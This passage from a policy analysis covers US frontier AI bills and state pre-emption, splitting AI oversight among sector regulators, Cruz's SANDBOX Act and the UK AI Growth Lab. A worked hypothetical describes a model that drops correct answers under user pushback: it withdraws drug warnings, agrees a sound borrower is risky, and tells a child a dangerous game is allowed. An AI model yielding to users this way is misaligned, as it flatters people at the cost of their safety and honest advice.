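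In its principles for a federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, accepts a narrow form of pre-emption on certain conditions. It also argues that the government must do the early safety checks itself, because a market of independent private verifiers does not exist yet. This is a weakness in the July bill, because the duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after Commerce licenses one with room for clients. If no qualified firm applied, or Commerce was slow to license one, that duty, the strongest part of the federal system, would not start, but the bill would already bar state audits.

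Critics also worry that a ceiling would preserve outdated rules, and this bill could do so in one important respect. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but may not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If a company could match a dangerous 2026 model with 5 × 10^25 operations by 2028, the new model would fall outside the bill, and only Congress could bring it in. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, but these are usually a reason to lower the threshold.

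The objection is less convincing for the content of the safety frameworks, because the Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements every year. But a cautious or industry-friendly Under Secretary could leave them unchanged, and states could not then act on what they had learned. The best answer to the critics was to keep the audits and emergency powers but let states set stricter rules, roughly as Trahan's revisions did.

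If states could set stricter rules than Congress, developers would have to follow the federal rules and watch for stricter ones in 50 states. Complying with separate state laws has probably cost little so far, because there are few frontier developers and the California and New York laws are very similar. The cost could grow if states adopted incompatible rules, such as different formats for the same audit. Congress could bar incompatible rules and still let states require more protection.

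### The Senate draft and the bills of late 2026

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, held talks on a separate Senate plan, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

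The senators were considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

A power to block releases in advance could prevent harm that section 8 would deal with only once it was imminent. But with no published text, nobody could tell how much state law the draft would displace, or whether its duty of care would be strict enough to justify displacing it. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said this was the only bill with a chance before 2027. Less than three weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that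 the senators might not introduce it before the election.

The House bill had slowed down too. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, had pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during testing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on July 23.

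Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI proposals, none of which would displace stronger state laws. It called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, had gone from an outline to a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

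All three would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. They therefore include most of the federal powers that supporters of the July bill wanted, without that bill's main drawback for the states.

| Proposal | Stricter state laws on frontier AI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Displaced for three years | Discussion draft, superseded by the FRONTIER Act |
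| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Displaced on three subjects, with no end date | Referred to two House committees; not passed |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Kept | Published in November; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Kept | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Kept | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Displaced | Talks stalled in September; no agreed bill |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to remain in place after the elections but sees a better chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Donald Trump will still be president, and his 2025 order called for a law that overrides the states. He could veto a bill that lets states set stricter rules than the federal standard. Unless two-thirds of both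 houses voted to override him, Democrats would then have to decide how much state authority to trade for federal audits and emergency powers.

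## One AI model under many sector regulators

The frontier AI bills in Congress deal with catastrophes. A model that gives a doctor bad advice, or helps a bank turn down a sound borrower, would rarely come near their thresholds. Catching such errors falls mostly to sector regulators, each of which sees the model only as a component of products in its own field. Senator Ted Cruz and the British government have each proposed central mechanisms to address this divided oversight by relaxing sector rules.

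### The same fault in four products

Suppose a general-purpose model has one fault: it gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. Four companies build products on it.

| Product | What the fault does | Main federal regulators | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant | Withdraws a correct warning about two drugs because the doctor disagrees | FDA | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, if the product counts as a medical device |
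| Bank's loan assistant | Agrees with a loan officer that a sound applicant looks risky | OCC or another bank regulator; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Records of how the bank tests the tool; specific reasons for refusing a loan |
| Car's voice assistant | Tells a driver to ignore a brake warning because the driver insists the car is fine | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Information about a suspected safety defect; a recall |
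| Talking toy | Agrees with a child that a dangerous game is allowed | Consumer Product Safety Commission; FTC | Laboratory tests for physical hazards; parents' consent before the toy collects data from children under 13 |

The FDA may never review the hospital assistant, because many programs that advise doctors or write up their notes fall outside its device rules. Bank examiners have better access, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons, but a tool that tends to agree with the loan officer can produce reasons that look sound. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the highway safety agency tends to learn of a fault from complaints and crashes. The toy could pass every required test and still give the dangerous advice, because those tests check for hazards such as lead and small parts.

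Each company can do something about its own product. It can add a second program that stops the assistant from withdrawing a warning, require a person to approve the result, restrict what the assistant discusses, or switch to another model. These measures work around the fault without removing it. Usually only the developer can retrain the model, examine the data that taught it to give way, and compare complaints from all four industries. (If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other companies can retrain their own copies, but then the developer can't correct those copies.)

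American regulators have some power over the developer. Bank regulators may examine certain companies that supply services to banks, and the FTC can sue a developer that deceives customers in most industries. But no federal agency has a general power to order a developer to fix an ordinary fault in a model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not apply to such faults, because it covers only imminent catastrophes. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, treats the model separately from the products built on it and gives the AI Office authority over the model.

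### What overlapping checks can catch

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that public agencies with the same job, which reformers often treat as waste, can form a system more reliable than any one of them. Engineers duplicate critical parts so that a machine keeps working when one part fails. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is the product of their individual chances of failure, so each extra part lowers it. Landau applied this reasoning to public agencies, which also make mistakes.

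Suppose three regulators independently check 1,000 products, each with one dangerous defect, and each regulator catches half of the defects it looks for. After the first check 500 defects remain, after the second 250, and after the third 125, so together the three catch 87.5%. A single regulator that catches 70% would miss 300 defects, more than twice as many. In general, *n* independent checks that each catch a share *p* of defects together catch a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

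Extra checks also block more safe products. If three independent regulators each wrongly block 5% of safe products, and any one of them can keep a product off the market, together they will block about 14%. Blocking a hospital tool that would have saved lives reduces safety as well as sales.

The law professor Jacob Gersen adds a political reason for overlap in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). Congress can give two agencies authority over one subject so that they compete, which may encourage each to develop expertise and gives Congress a second source of information. The opposite problem is underlap, where a subject falls between agencies. The toy's conversation comes close to this, because one regulator checks the toy's parts and another checks how it handles data, but neither has detailed rules on what it may tell a child.

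Each of the four products may get only one check rather than four, because the FDA doesn't inspect loan software and bank examiners don't inspect toys. The products share a model, but if the FDA finds the fault and the hospital's supplier adds a filter, the other three are no safer. They benefit only if the FDA's finding reaches the developer, who can correct the model, or the other regulators, who can look for the same behaviour.

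### When the checks are no longer independent

The calculation above fails if all three regulators rely on the same evidence. Suppose they all work from the developer's own test report, which omits 400 of the 1,000 defects. Each regulator still catches 500 defects, but only from the 600 in the report, so it misses one in six of those. Only about 3 of the reported defects get past all three regulators, but so do the 400 omitted ones, so the regulators catch about 597 in total.

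Regulators may also do less work because they expect others to find the problem. The FDA might assume that bank examiners have tested the model's general reliability, while the examiners assume that the FDA has. If each regulator then catches 30% of problems instead of 50%, three independent checks together catch 65.7%.

| Arrangement | Defects caught out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks that each catch half | 875 |
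| One better check | 700 |
| Three checks that each catch half and use a report omitting 400 defects | About 597 |
| Three independent checks that each catch 30% | 657 |

If the shared report omits more than 300 defects, adding more regulators who read it cannot match the single better check. This is a realistic danger for AI because a developer typically knows far more about its model's training and testing than any customer does.

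Law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi favour coordinating agencies over merging them in most cases. Their *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) discusses tools such as mandatory consultation, written agreements between agencies and joint rulemaking. The EPA and the highway safety agency used joint rulemaking to set greenhouse gas and fuel-economy standards for cars. Each agency kept its own legal responsibilities, and carmakers got rules designed to work together.

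Coordination can undermine regulators' independence if they agree on a conclusion before doing their own tests. For AI models, each regulator should ideally test the product in its own field first, then share the results with the other regulators and the developer. Regulators could still agree in advance on a common format for records, which would spare companies some duplicated work without making every regulator depend on one test.

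### The argument for a central regulator

A central regulator with access to the model could order the developer to correct the fault once, and the correction would reach all four products. Sector regulators working separately might each take months to find it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fault injures ten people a month in each of the four fields. If the sector regulators stop it after two, four, six and eight months, 200 people are hurt. If a central regulator has the model corrected after two months, 80 are hurt.

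Expertise is another reason to centralise. Few sector agencies can pay for a team able to examine how a frontier model behaves, and building one team is easier than building a dozen. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), acknowledges that some regulators have gaps in their AI skills. It proposes that a central body draw on what the government's AI Security Institute learns about advanced models.

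Central expertise can't replace knowledge of the setting. A model specialist may discover that the assistant gives in too easily but not know which drug warnings doctors already ignore, or how a six-year-old tests a toy. Retraining that fixes one product can also damage another. A model trained to resist correction more might protect a driver but reject a doctor's accurate information about a patient. Sector regulators would therefore need to recheck the retrained model in their own fields.

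These are good reasons for an office that can inspect models and order repairs, but much weaker reasons for one whose main power is to lift sector rules, as in the American and British proposals.

### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company gets help with the rules or an exemption from some of them. The *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Ted Cruz introduced on September 10, 2025, would put the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, in charge of a programme of exemptions.

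A company would apply to the director and name each federal rule it wanted lifted. Then:

1. The director sends the application to every agency whose rules are involved, within 14 days.
2. Each agency decides on its own rules within 90 days and can ask for one 30-day extension. If it misses the deadline, the director presumes that it does not object.
3. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns. If so, the director approves the waiver.
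4. The company signs an agreement with the director and the agency's head on how it will reduce the risks.

The director can therefore overrule a sector regulator on the substance of a safety objection. The agency's head might still be able to block a waiver, because it takes effect only once the head has signed an agreement, and the bill does not specify what happens if the head refuses. A president who supported the waiver could pressure most agency heads to sign.

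The director may also apply for waivers on the ground that they would advance AI in the United States. If an agency refuses, the director writes a statement answering its objections and then apparently decides whether that statement is good enough. Companies can apply to use any waiver the director obtains.

Waivers under the bill could cover agency rules and guidance, including rules that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not acts of Congress or state law. This would protect people unevenly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected borrowers the right to specific reasons, so that right would stay in force. Parents' control over the data that online services collect from young children depends heavily on an FTC rule, so a waiver could remove much of that control for the talking toy. Federal vehicle safety standards are also agency rules, so they could be waived too.

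Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or to seek a court order. Criminal penalties would also remain, except for breaches of the waived rules. Keeping lawsuits matters because the threat of being sued seems to make medical devices safer. But a lawsuit based on a company's breach of a federal rule could become harder to win once that rule was waived for the company.

Agencies must weigh a plan's risks against its benefits, which include jobs, innovation and the efficiency of the applicant's own business. The bill defines economic risk narrowly, as likely "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. A wrongly refused loan might not count as an economic risk, though an agency could still raise unfair treatment as a separate risk.

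A waiver lasts two years, and the director can renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years. The director must renew on request unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and can't fix the breach. Companies must report harm to consumers within 72 hours. But the bill provides for early cancellation only if a company breaks its agreement, so a product could hurt people while its maker kept the waiver. A careful agency would insist on a clause in the agreement that lets it stop the trial.

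The director would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, which Congress would consider under a faster procedure. The list could include any waivable rule that the director thought Congress should repeal "for any reason", even if no trial had tested the effects of waiving it. This provision supports the criticism in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress in September 2026, that the bill is a mechanism for broad deregulation. *Letter opposing S.2750 (Cruz)*, signed by the National Consumer Law Center and other groups, objects to waivers lasting up to a decade.

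The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* argues that developers need room to test and launch products that outdated or inflexible rules hold back, and that the bill has safeguards against fraud and threats to health and safety. Some old rules do obstruct safer products, for instance by assuming that a human will perform a task a machine now does better. That is a strong argument for trials, but it doesn't explain why the science office should have the final say when a sector regulator objects.

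LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. Like the frontier AI bills, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

Britain's plan would relax rules through legislation instead of appeals against regulators' decisions. Parliament would pass an act letting ministers create sandboxes. Ministers would then use secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less than a full act, to change particular rules for a particular kind of trial. Companies would apply for licences with conditions attached.

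DSIT described two ways to run the trials. In the first, a central government lab could supervise them, with sector regulators on an oversight committee. In the second, a lead regulator could run each sandbox and form a consortium with other regulators when a product crosses sectors. The department expected the first to suit products used in many sectors and the second to suit fields that need specialist knowledge.

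Neither version settles whether a regulator could block a trial it thought unsafe. Ministers could get around the regulator's decision by changing the law it enforces. In *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), which set out plans for new laws, the government promises to preserve regulators' operational independence. But a regulator can be free to run its own investigations and still have no say over which rules ministers suspend.

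| | SANDBOX Act | UK plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who relaxes a rule | The agency responsible, or the OSTP director on appeal | Ministers, through secondary legislation |
| Can the centre overrule a sector regulator? | Yes | In effect, by changing the law; regulators' right to object is unsettled |
| What it cannot relax | Acts of Congress, state law, consumers' existing right to sue | Planned "red lines" for safety, consumers, workers, fundamental rights and intellectual property; legal redress |
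| How long an exemption lasts | Two years, renewable up to ten | Limited, but no length set |
| Grounds for stopping early | Breach of the company's agreement | Risks that emerge during the trial |
| Position in late 2026 | In a Senate committee | Powers still proposed; advisory trial under way |

The British plan has the broader list of protections, but the list is only an intention until Parliament passes a law. The government has gone further on intellectual property. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister confirmed in May 2026 that the Lab would not suspend intellectual property protections.

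The promise on safety is hard to reconcile with one of DSIT's examples. British regulations on medical radiation make registered professionals responsible for each X-ray or CT scan and for interpreting the result. A program can flag a suspicious shadow but can't issue the report alone, and DSIT suggests a trial in which it could. If ministers could never alter a safety provision, they presumably couldn't allow that trial, so the red line can't cover every safety rule.

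The radiology trial might still make patients safer. According to the briefing notes, nearly 750,000 imaging cases in a year waited more than four weeks for a report, and each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. A program slightly less accurate than a radiologist could save lives if it found cancers a month sooner, but it could also lead to deaths if it missed cancers that a radiologist would have caught. A supervised trial is a sensible way to find out which effect is larger.

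DSIT's evidence for sandboxes is mostly about benefits to business. The department cites a 40% reduction in time to market under a scheme run by Britain's financial regulator and expects companies in the Lab to attract 6.6 times as much investment, but neither figure measures harm to customers.

The government plans to create the powers through its Regulating for Growth Bill. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), its July guidance for businesses, promises a power to pause or stop tests if risks emerge, and a route for making successful changes permanent. In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) said the powers would be ready to use in 2027. As of November 25, the bill was still only a proposal, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026).

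A weaker version already exists. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) announced that four regulators, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the data protection regulator, would help companies testing AI in legal work. The lab opened to applications on August 3 and offers no safe harbour from enforcement, according to Find Grant's *AI Growth Lab*. This is close to the coordination that Freeman and Rossi recommend, since a company can talk to several regulators together and each regulator keeps its powers.

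### How far a mistaken waiver reaches

A central office's mistake can spread as widely as its corrections. Suppose the OSTP director accepts a developer's evidence that its model reliably stands by safety warnings, but the evidence is wrong. The FDA, bank regulators and the highway safety agency would each decide separately on a waiver application. If they all refused, the director could still overrule them all because of that one mistaken belief.

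Suppose any regulator, central or sectoral, has a 10% chance of wrongly granting a waiver.

| | Four independent sector decisions | One central decision for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sectors with a mistaken waiver | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a mistake in at least one sector | About 34% | 10% |
| Chance of a mistake in all four | 0.01% | 10% |

If the central office is only as skilled as the sector regulators, centralising the decision leaves the average number of mistakes unchanged and makes it more likely that there will be none. But it also makes mistakes in all four sectors at once a thousand times as likely. If the central office is twice as skilled, with a 5% chance of error, the average falls by half, but an error in all four sectors is still 500 times as likely as with independent decisions. The sector regulators lose part of this advantage if they all rely on the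 developer's report, because their decisions are then less independent.

A mistake that reaches every sector is also harder to notice. Economists could estimate the effect of the OCC's 2004 exemption because they could compare exempt lenders with those that still had to obey state law. Waivers for a few companies in a limited trial would allow a similar comparison, which is a strength of the British plan. A waiver that every company could use would leave few products under the old rule for comparison.

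Letting sector regulators suspend a waiver in their own field could limit the damage. The hospital's regulator would see patients hurt by withdrawn drug warnings long before anyone had evidence from cars or toys. The SANDBOX Act would require the company to report those injuries to the agency within three days. But while the company kept to its agreement, the agency could not restore the waived rule unless the agency had negotiated that right in advance.
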